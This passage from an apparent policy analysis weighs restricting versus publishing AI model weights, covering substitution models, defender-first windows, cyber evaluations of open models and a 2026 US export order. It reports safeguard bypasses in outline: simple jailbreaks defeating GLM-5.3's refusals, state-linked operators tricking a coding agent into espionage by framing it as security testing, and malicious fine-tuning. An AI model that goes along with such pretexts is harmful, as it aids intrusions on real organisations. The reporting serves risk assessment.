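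A policymaker may care more about what a group can do by a particular date. By time t, the group has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Release guarantees access, so it raises the probability that the group has the model or a substitute by only e^(−λt). If the model is worth q units of capability to the group, release adds q·e^(−λt) units of expected capability.

| Group | Expected wait under restriction | Added by release, after one year | Added by release, after three years |
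|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries (λ = 0.95) | 1.05 years | 0.39q | 0.06q |
| Distributed defenders (λ = 0.70) | 1.43 years | 0.50q | 0.12q |
| Opportunists with no substitute (λ near 0) | Indefinite | Nearly q | Nearly q |

If the model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, release adds more to defenders at every later date, because they are less likely to have found an alternative. At the baseline values of q, 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, release adds more to adversaries for about the first seven months and more to defenders after that. If the model were five times as useful for attack as for defence, adversaries would gain more for over six years.

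The order also changes if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, Commey calculates that release adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders after one year. Large technology companies that defend their own networks may well be in this position, even if hospitals are not.

### What can outweigh the delay

These results show who gains capability, which is only part of what determines whether people are safer. The largest complication is the harm opportunists might do. Suppose q is 1 for everyone, and a unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in sophisticated adversaries' hands. After one year, release is ahead by 0.11 (0.50 minus 0.39). But opportunists gain nearly a full unit, and if they do even a ninth as much harm with it as sophisticated adversaries would, the advantage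 disappears. An irreversible loss worth more than 0.11, such as harm from a danger discovered only after publication, would also erase it.

Commey also calculates how quickly sophisticated adversaries must find a substitute before publishing is better than controlled access, using a simplified version of the formal model in which harm rises in proportion to capability. Controlled access is most valuable if adversaries never find a substitute, because it then prevents all the harm they would do with the AI model. Let θ (theta) be its net advantage over publishing in that case, as a share of the harm it prevents. The two policies are equally good when adversaries find substitutes at a rate of ρθ/(1 − θ), and publishing is better above that rate.

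Suppose the other effects of publishing (wider benefits and stronger defence, minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible loss) are worth a quarter of that harm. Then θ is 0.75 and the threshold is 1.05, so publishing is better if adversaries expect to find a substitute within about 11 months. If the other effects are worth half of that harm, the threshold falls to 0.35, so publishing is better even if adversaries expect to wait almost three years for a substitute.

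If the other effects of publishing add up to zero or less, there is no threshold, and controlled access is better no matter how quickly adversaries find alternatives. This limits the argument that restrictions are pointless because adversaries have alternatives. Fast substitution removes a security benefit of restriction, but the reason to publish still has to come from what defenders and other users gain.

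The argument for publishing a model is easiest to make when a state adversary already has an equivalent one. Restriction then does nothing to that adversary, and the choice depends on whether the gains to defenders and other users exceed the opportunistic misuse and irreversible loss. An American restriction on a model no better than Kimi K3 would barely hinder a government with plenty of chips, which could run Kimi K3 instead. It could still hinder a small criminal group, since Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerator chips.

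Safeguards can be worth including even though experts can remove them. In the model's baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. Whether the benefit outweighs the loss depends on how much opportunistic misuse there would be without them.

### When a defender-first window works

A defender-first window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If selected defenders finish at rate μ, adversaries find a substitute at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, Commey gives the probability of success as μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish first with no deadline, and the second factor accounts for the deadline.

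In the baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders take just under five months on average. A six-month window then succeeds about 60% of the time and a one-year window about 70%. No window, however long, succeeds more than 72% of the time. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and making it longer barely helps. A government that wants a window to work should therefore probably put more effort into speeding up repairs than into lengthening the window.

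Repairs may well be slow. According to a Lawfare article, advanced AI so far seems to help much more with finding flaws than with developing patches. Administrators also have to install the patches while keeping their systems running. Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that defenders can use the time before a capability spreads in ways that need not involve AI. One suggestion is a large programme to teach infrastructure operators about likely attacks and help them change their security practices. This could raise μ without giving anyone extra access to the model.

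The theory of such windows comes from older work on software flaws. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how long a public body should keep a flaw secret while the vendor prepares a patch. Vendors typically take longer than is best for society, and a shorter secrecy period pushes them to work faster. Commey treats the defenders' speed as fixed, so a longer window can only raise the chance of an exclusive head start. If defenders slow down when they have more time, a longer window could lower that chance.

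*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for windows. In its model, a laboratory chooses when attackers and defenders each get its new AI model, and the two sides then race to exploit or repair software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a working exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw and then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install.

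To estimate how long each step takes with help from an AI model, Landolt and colleagues gave benchmark results to five security experts simulated with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the estimates imply that a working exploit takes about seven weeks on average and a shipped patch about ten. For GPT-4o, the oldest model they considered, the two times are roughly equal, with defenders slightly faster. By these estimates, newer models have helped attackers more than defenders.

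Defenders gain little when attackers get the same model. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while defenders' overall losses barely change. A window works better because defenders use the new model while attackers still have the previous one. For Mythos Preview with two flaws, the best window lasts 24 weeks and lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Landolt and colleagues also reran the model with capability estimates drawn at random from the range of the simulated experts' answers. A window was the best policy in 80% to 95% of these runs, depending on which model the laboratory was releasing.

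Two assumptions limit that robustness. The weekly cost of delay has no basis in public data, and Landolt and colleagues set it within the range where an intermediate window is best. If the cost were high enough, immediate release would be best. They also assume that attackers cannot find a substitute during the window. At Commey's baseline rate, sophisticated adversaries would have about a 35% chance of finding one within 24 weeks, which would end the protection early.

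### Simulations of all four policies

Commey also compares the four policies in a fuller simulation, in which harm grows disproportionately with the gap between adversaries and defenders. With the baseline inputs, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best (−1.067), slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights (−1.112). Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights score −1.955.

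A temporary restriction therefore does best in the baseline, even though adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders. It postpones opportunistic misuse and irreversible loss, and gives selected defenders the model in the meantime. The best length found, 1.72 years, means little because it is close to the two-year maximum the simulation allowed.

Each of the four policies is best under some conditions. Minimally restricted weights are best when there is very little opportunistic misuse for safeguards to prevent. Safeguarded weights are best when misuse is moderate, and over a wider range as adversaries get faster. The window is best when misuse is more severe. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

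Commey compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of them, the window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones, where it almost tied with safeguarded weights.

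In the simulations, controlled access wins less often when adversaries are faster relative to defenders. Its share of wins falls from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the adversaries' range to 12.9% in the fastest. Opportunistic misuse has a much larger effect, raising that share from 2.5% when misuse is low to 38.2% when it is high. The number of less capable attackers therefore matters more in these simulations than capable adversaries such as China, which debates about open models tend to concentrate on.

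### Where innovation enters the models

Commey represents innovation only as part of a broad benefit that also includes privacy, competition and local control. Each policy has a fixed annual benefit: 0.08 for controlled access, 0.17 during a defender-first window, 0.34 for safeguarded open weights and 0.40 for minimally restricted ones. Commey assumes that more open policies bring larger benefits and asks whether those benefits are worth the risk. The model doesn't represent how a restriction changes research or business.

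This assumption decides one of the main comparisons. In the baseline, safeguarded open weights score 0.347 higher than controlled access. The difference in their yearly benefits is 0.26, which comes to about 0.74 over time at the model's discount rate. If the two policies brought equal benefits, leaving only the security terms to separate them, controlled access would score about 0.40 higher, even though adversaries in the baseline find substitutes faster than defenders do. Someone who thinks restrictions do little harm to innovation could therefore accept the rest of the baseline and prefer controlled access.

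Landolt and colleagues include even less about innovation. They count only a loss for each week the laboratory holds the model back, and this loss is the same whether the delay inconveniences a few customers or stalls a field of research.

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a winner-takes-all race among AI developers and defines innovation as their scientific progress. A developer that opens its model gains from outside contributions, such as bug fixes, and from a better reputation that helps it recruit. Its rivals gain too, because they can learn from the model and build on it. Since each developer wants to be as far ahead of its best rival as possible, it opens its model only if it gains more than that rival does.

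Developers who are behind have more reason to open their models, because a leader learns little from a weaker model. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) uses an economic model of a single firm's decision and similarly finds that a firm has stronger reasons to stay closed the further it is ahead of the open alternatives. This may help explain why Chinese companies publish their best models while Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs private. It also implies that a ban on publishing weights would most affect companies trying to catch up.

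A race between developers can produce less openness than would be best for overall progress. Suppose that opening a model adds 1 unit to its developer's progress and 2 to a rival's. Neither of two competing developers opens its model, because doing so would help its rival more than itself, yet their combined progress would be 6 units higher if both did. The condition Mladenovic and colleagues give for competition to maximise total progress appears to be mistaken, because this example meets it. Their model also leaves out misuse. If opening a model never sets anyone back, restricting openness can only reduce total progress, and the model can't show when that loss is worth accepting.

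*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines innovation as the effort a business puts into adapting someone else's model. In its scenario, a developer sets a licence fee and a level of openness, a business builds an application on the developer's model, and a rival model arrives later. Openness makes the first model easier to adapt, but it also makes switching to the rival easier because the business can reuse public tools and configurations. Experience with the first model gives the business a reason to stay with it.

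The developer's best strategy depends on how much that experience is worth. If it is worth little, the developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If it is worth more, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. If it is worth a great deal, the developer can lower its fee to encourage use and then be more open without losing the customer.

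Xu and colleagues find that requiring full openness can lead a developer to give up on keeping its customer and charge more straight away. The higher fee can reduce early adaptation enough to leave society worse off, which they call an openness trap. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) examines a related case in which a regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source, and the developer then chooses how open to make its model.

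Xu and colleagues study requirements to be open, but their equations can also be used to make a rough estimate of a restriction's effects. In one of their numerical examples, full openness reduces the cost of a given adaptation by 60%. If the model were fully closed and the developer charged the same fee, the business adapting it would put 60% less effort into its first version. The developer might respond by lowering its fee, which would reduce the loss. Because the equations treat the quality of the underlying model as fixed, the estimate covers harm to companies that build on models, not to research at the leading laboratories.

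None of these four models includes both a business deciding whether to innovate and an adversary looking for a substitute, so they leave out some ways the two could affect each other. For instance, an American restriction might push start-ups towards Chinese open models, and adversaries could also use the start-ups' improvements to those models.

### How well the assumptions hold

Commey assumes constant rates, which means that a group's chance of finding a substitute next month does not depend on how long it has been looking. This is unrealistic for an adversary that is training its own model and gets closer every month. If such an adversary always needed between 10 and 14 months, with an average of one year, it would never find a substitute during a six-month restriction. A constant rate with the same average would give it a 39% chance of finding one in that time. Constant rates can therefore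 make short restrictions look less effective than they are.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how a capability spreads as training gets cheaper. The biggest spenders on computing get it first, and by the time smaller spenders get it, the biggest have something better. A well-funded state would usually get a substitute before a small defender did, as in Commey's baseline, but the delay would be easier to predict.

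The assumption that groups find substitutes independently is also doubtful, because a single public release can supply adversaries and defenders on the same day. The simulations leave out such shared sources and so overstate the harm from controlled access. With the baseline rates and independent searches, there is about a 30% chance that after a year adversaries have a substitute and defenders don't. If public releases account for 0.5 of each group's rate, that chance falls to about 18%. The access advantage and the figures in the table are unaffected, because they depend only on each group's own rate.

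But the same public releases would also reach opportunists, who Commey assumes have almost no substitutes. If they too found substitutes at a rate of 0.5, release would add about 0.61q to their expected capability after a year instead of nearly q. The main argument against publishing is therefore weaker when other developers keep publishing comparable models, which is also when sophisticated adversaries find substitutes fastest.

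Access is all or nothing in Commey's model, but real substitutes are often partial. A substitute might be good enough to find software flaws but not to carry out an intrusion on its own. Having the weights is also different from being able to use them, which Commey tests by adding delays between release and effective use. With baseline inputs, immediate safeguarded release then beats a defender-first window only if defenders put the AI model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries do. A small organisation that must raise money for hardware before running the model is unlikely to do so.

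Applying these models to a real release would require measurements that don't exist yet. Commey lists six, including how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm attackers who depend on a public release would cause. Researchers can measure how far open models trail closed ones, but a group's wait can be shorter or longer than that lag. A spy agency may steal a model before a rival developer publishes anything similar, while a small hospital may still be unable to run the rival's model long after its release.

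## Tests and observed misuse: what open release adds to risk

Nobody has measured how quickly adversaries and defenders find substitutes, but governments and research groups do test what AI models can do. If those tests could reliably identify the few dangerous models, officials could restrict only those. So far the tests have been good at ranking models but much less helpful in showing which ones add enough danger to justify a restriction.

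### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. After the launch, two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined how well the model could attack computer systems. They published the results on 23 July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

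One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert.

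| | GLM-5.2 (previous best open-weight model) | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | Not reported | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

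The 76% average comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and the other figures come from the assessment itself. The figures suggest that releasing Kimi K3 added somewhat to what attackers could already download, but much less than releasing a top American model would have.

Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. From that success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody gives it a way in. A one-in-ten success rate is not very reassuring if attempts are cheap, and a run of the same length with GLM-5.2 costs an estimated $46. On a real network, though, nine failures might well alert somebody, whereas the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its builders had also deliberately left a path through it.

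The testers also caution that they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks in one piece of software, so the estimate has a wide margin of error. They also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

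That choice makes sense for comparing abilities, but customers get the closed models with the safeguards on. An attacker who cannot get around those safeguards may find a weaker model that attempts whatever they ask more useful than a stronger one that refuses. The assessment therefore probably understates what Kimi K3 offered attackers, compared with the closed models they could buy.

### What followed within five months

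The results were soon out of date. In mid-August Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Testers may have set up the benchmark differently, but the upward trend is clear. The security firm Irregular then ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

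Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research group's findings, describes a more practical test. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker using this method doesn't need to discover a flaw, because the fix reveals where it was.

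Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, one of the two Anthropic models in the June order, on the institute's new simulated networks. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Neither completed the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already completed.

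Ten attempts are too few to rank two models this close. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed in two or fewer of ten attempts about 38% of the time, so Kimi's lead could easily be luck, and "comparable" is a fair description. Each successful attack cost about $42, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

These releases illustrate how small additions to marginal risk build up. Kimi K3 scored only eight points above GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3, released within about two months of GLM-5.2, scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. Even if an official had been able to block Kimi K3, doing so would have achieved little, because a stronger substitute arrived so quickly.

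### How far open models trail closed ones

Such results are usually summarised as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Recent estimates range from a few months to a year.

| Source | Abilities covered | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with 2025 data | General | About a year |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
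| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The year-long figure in Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from Epoch AI's general index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch's own figure for the average gap in October 2025 was about three months, so the estimate depends heavily on the method, even when the data come from one organisation. In May 2026, Epoch estimated the average gap at eight points on the index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

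The British estimate rests on more direct comparisons. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, then tested it on the longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February 2026. On the simulated attack "The Last Ones", it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence of the gap because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

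For most of 2025, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models. In December 2026 it reported that the newer gap of 4 to 7 months had "broadly held". Barry's October analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and found a gap at the upper end of that range.

All of these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have reached now. Policymakers want to know when open models will reach the level of today's best closed ones, and that lag can be different if progress speeds up or stalls. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, which DeepSeek's R1 matched on one measure 4.3 months later. It isn't obvious whether those 4.3 months are the gap at the start of the period or at the end.

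According to the same analysis, the gap may look somewhat wider than it is. The first model to reach a given score may have done so partly by luck, and testers tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky.

Biological risk is harder to assess than cyber risk, and AISI warns against drawing inferences about other abilities from its cyber results. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but they cannot responsibly let a novice try to make a pathogen. Biological tests therefore rely on questions and partial tasks, whose connection to real harm is less certain. A four-month lag in general ability does not mean that open models are also four months behind in helping someone build a biological weapon.

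### When a rule takes longer than the lag

Export rules are slow by comparison. Ten months after the Commerce Department promised to replace its January 2025 framework, it withdrew the draft replacement.

Suppose officials begin drafting a rule on the day a closed model reaches a worrying new level of capability, and the rule takes effect nine months later. If open-weight models trail closed ones by five months, a comparable model will have been available for anyone to download for four months by then. Listing the original model would restrict an ability that adversaries already had. An is-informed letter is much faster, but it binds only the company that receives it.

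The lag between closed and open-weight models can also give officials time to write rules. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models during 2027. Officials who know what closed models can do could therefore write a rule about an ability before any open-weight model has it. But the rule would have to bind whoever publishes that model. The open-weight models that have led these hacking tests are Chinese, and an American licence requirement does not normally stop a Beijing company from publishing its own work.

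A restriction on a closed model is more likely to hold, though perhaps only until a comparable open model is released. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and the weights of a comparable open model were public by November. Five months is long enough for an organised defender to repair important systems, but far too short for a policy meant to deny China an ability indefinitely.

### Testing for the worst case

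The tests described so far measure models roughly as their developers released them. But people who download a model can remove its safeguards and train it further, so a dangerous ability may be easier to reach than these tests suggest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning, in which testers train the model to do harm.

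In August 2025, before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in several years, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas. One version practised biological tasks with access to a web browser, and another practised hacking challenges. The trained versions fell short of OpenAI's own danger threshold, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* also records. They did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below the threshold. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss was slightly ahead on some biology tests but did not advance the state of the art by much.

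The second comparison measures marginal risk directly, so it is more useful for deciding on a restriction. A model can fall below every danger threshold and still be the best tool an attacker can download, or it can exceed a threshold that other published models have already passed. The study's weakness is that OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and wanted to release the model. The result may also become outdated, because somebody in 2027 may know better ways to train gpt-oss than OpenAI did in 2025, and OpenAI can't take the weights back.

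Moonshot has since published a comparison of filtered and unfiltered versions of its model, which Maier (2026) summarises in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The company found that the model became better at exploiting flaws as its later training expanded, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. It removed security-related material from the training data of the version it planned to release, then tested that version and an unfiltered one on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released one solved 81%.

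Eighty-one percent is a high score for a model that anyone can download, and a user might raise it by training the model further on the kind of material Moonshot removed. In its defence, Moonshot says that it doesn't want open weights to extend the limit of what AI can do in hacking, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. This marginal-risk argument relies on closed models being full substitutes for Kimi, and they aren't when their safeguards stop an attacker.

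In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the result. Still, the finding agrees with AISI's experience that refusals by Kimi K3.1 Pro and other open-weight models rarely got in the way of its tests.

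### Misuse and military use in practice

The best-documented case of actual misuse involves a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the operators tricked the model into treating the work as defensive security testing. The model then carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the model's work because it tended to invent results.

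This case is evidence that keeping weights private doesn't stop adversaries from using a model, since the operators needed only accounts and a plausible story. But the public knows about the campaign because Anthropic could see it on its own service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have had logs to examine. Counts of known incidents will therefore tend to overstate how much closed models are misused compared with open ones.

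The clearest public evidence of military use of an open-weight model by a US adversary dates from November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool called ChatBIT. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy. The team had trained the tool on military dialogue to answer questions and help with intelligence work. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised, and that an outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in its own AI.

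This episode shows that publishing American models gives Chinese military researchers access to them. But the evidence was a research paper, which does not establish that the army deployed the tool or gained an advantage from it. Whatever help Llama gave these researchers in 2024, an American open-weight model would give them less now, because they can download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

US military users also benefit from openness. Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US defence and security agencies and their contractors, despite its general ban on military use. Scale AI adapted the model into Defense Llama, for tasks such as planning operations. An agency can run an open-weight model on a classified network with no connection to the developer, and the developer cannot later withdraw it. A rule that discouraged American companies from publishing weights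 could leave these users more dependent on a few closed suppliers.

Neither the espionage campaign nor ChatBIT shows how much harm open release has added overall. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. This suggests that ordinary security work would have prevented much of the damage, whether the attackers used open or closed models. Their observation is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are considerably better at hacking than the one used in the espionage campaign.

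### Thresholds based on computation

A selective rule needs a threshold that developers and officials can apply to a particular model. The American framework set it at 10^26 training operations. Companies know early how much computation a model's training will take, and that amount tends to rise with the model's ability, all else being equal.

Everything else has not stayed the same. Estimates in a dataset from Epoch AI show how loose the connection has become:

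| Model | Weights | Estimated training operations | Score on Epoch's general index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Closed | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

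Training computation is a poor measure of ability across different developers and years. Kimi K2.5 scores about the same as Grok 4 but used roughly one eighty-sixth of the computation, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is far more capable than GPT-4 but used a fifth as much. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover Grok 4 and miss GPT-5, which scores higher. The computation figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are rough guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this conclusion.

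Lowering the computation threshold would cover more of the capable open models, but also more harmless ones. A limit of 4 × 10^24 would include Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, along with GPT-4, which is obsolete, and the larger gpt-oss model, which OpenAI's worst-case tests had placed below the company's danger level.

Even a perfect measure of general ability would be a poor measure of danger. Kimi K3 ranked third among all model families on several general benchmarks in the same month that it failed to achieve code execution on any of 41 flaws. A few months later, its successor was matching Mythos 5 at hacking, although Moonshot appears to have built it on the same base with further training. A limit on training also doesn't account for the computation people use when they run a model, which affects its ability too. Models tend to get further through AISI's simulated attacks when they can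 process more text.

Computation is too crude a measure for deciding which models to restrict, but it may still be useful for deciding which to test first, especially among American developers whose records officials can inspect.

### What a capability threshold would need

A capability threshold would target the danger directly, but somebody has to choose the test. In the same week of July 2026, Kimi K3 would have been covered by a rule that applied to any model that completed "The Last Ones" at least once, but not by one that required arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since the first would reflect a worry about small organisations with weak defences and the second a worry about attacks on widely used software.

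The rule would also have to say how hard testers must try. They could test the model as released or after malicious fine-tuning, and allow one attempt or a hundred. AISI says its tests probably slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Testers would then need to compare the result with what people can already download. Commey wants a release review to also count the users newly enabled by public access, which no benchmark measures.

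A capability threshold is also hard to apply in cyber security, because the models most likely to exceed it are the ones defenders most want. ChinaTechNews reports that GLM-5.3, in work with Chinese universities and security firms, found 2,436 verified flaws across 269 software projects. Human engineers had missed many of them for years. A model that finds flaws for repair can also find them for attack, so a threshold based on this skill would restrict some of the best repair tools as well as tools for attack. A threshold may separate harmful from legitimate use more clearly in biology, because far fewer people have a legitimate need for detailed help with dangerous pathogens.

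The last requirement is that testing happen before release. Moonshot left eleven days between launching Kimi K3 online and its deadline for publishing the weights, and it announced the same gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The British and American testers managed a partial assessment of Kimi K3 in that time. AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in December, after the weights were public. A full worst-case test also requires fine-tuning the model, which outsiders cannot freely do until they have the weights. Unless Moonshot and Z.ai share their weights early, the most informative tests of their models can begin only when it is too late to stop the release.

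## The June 2026 US order restricting two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two models it had released three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order restricted access by recipient, and it was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Both models were closed, and customers used them on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, so the case bears on open-weight models only indirectly. Anthropic could switch its models off within hours, but if it had published the weights on 9 June, it could not have recalled copies downloaded before the order. The case is still a useful test of whether a company that handles every request can identify the people a government wants to exclude. If Anthropic can't, a site that offers weights for download is unlikely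 to be able to.

### From the letter to the return of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government.

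Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not restrict the company's other models, the strongest of which was Opus 4.8.

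| Date (2026) | What changed | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected defenders |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign persons, and Anthropic shuts both models down | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts named organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 | Mythos 5: more than 100 US companies and agencies |
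| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | As before, until the next day |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Fable 5: the public |

Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the exemption of 26 June also covered the foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic itself. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The count of more than 100 organisations comes from Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). S&P Global (2026) calls the final step a partial reversal, but Anthropic says Commerce lifted the controls on both models.

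### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic said it shut the models down for Americans too because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Websites can usually estimate a visitor's location, but the order depended on nationality and immigration status. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have let in a French engineer on a work visa in Boston, who was a foreign person, and shut out an American on holiday in Paris, who was not. Checking passports would not have been enough either, since a French citizen with permanent residence in the United States doesn't count as a foreign person. Anthropic would have needed immigration documents from some of its customers.

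Many of the people who use a hosted model have no account with its developer. A start-up might build a tax adviser on Fable 5 and pass customers' questions to Anthropic through the API. Anthropic would not know who typed each question, so the start-up would have to check its customers. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such internal controls.

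Export rules expect a seller to check a buyer before a shipment leaves. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that the order applied rules built around separate transfers to a service that anyone can call at any time. Errors add up quickly at that scale. If ten million foreigners tried to use a model and the checks wrongly let through one in a thousand, 10,000 of them would have access, and the government might treat each as an unlicensed export. Turning everyone away was the safest way to avoid penalties. (Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.)

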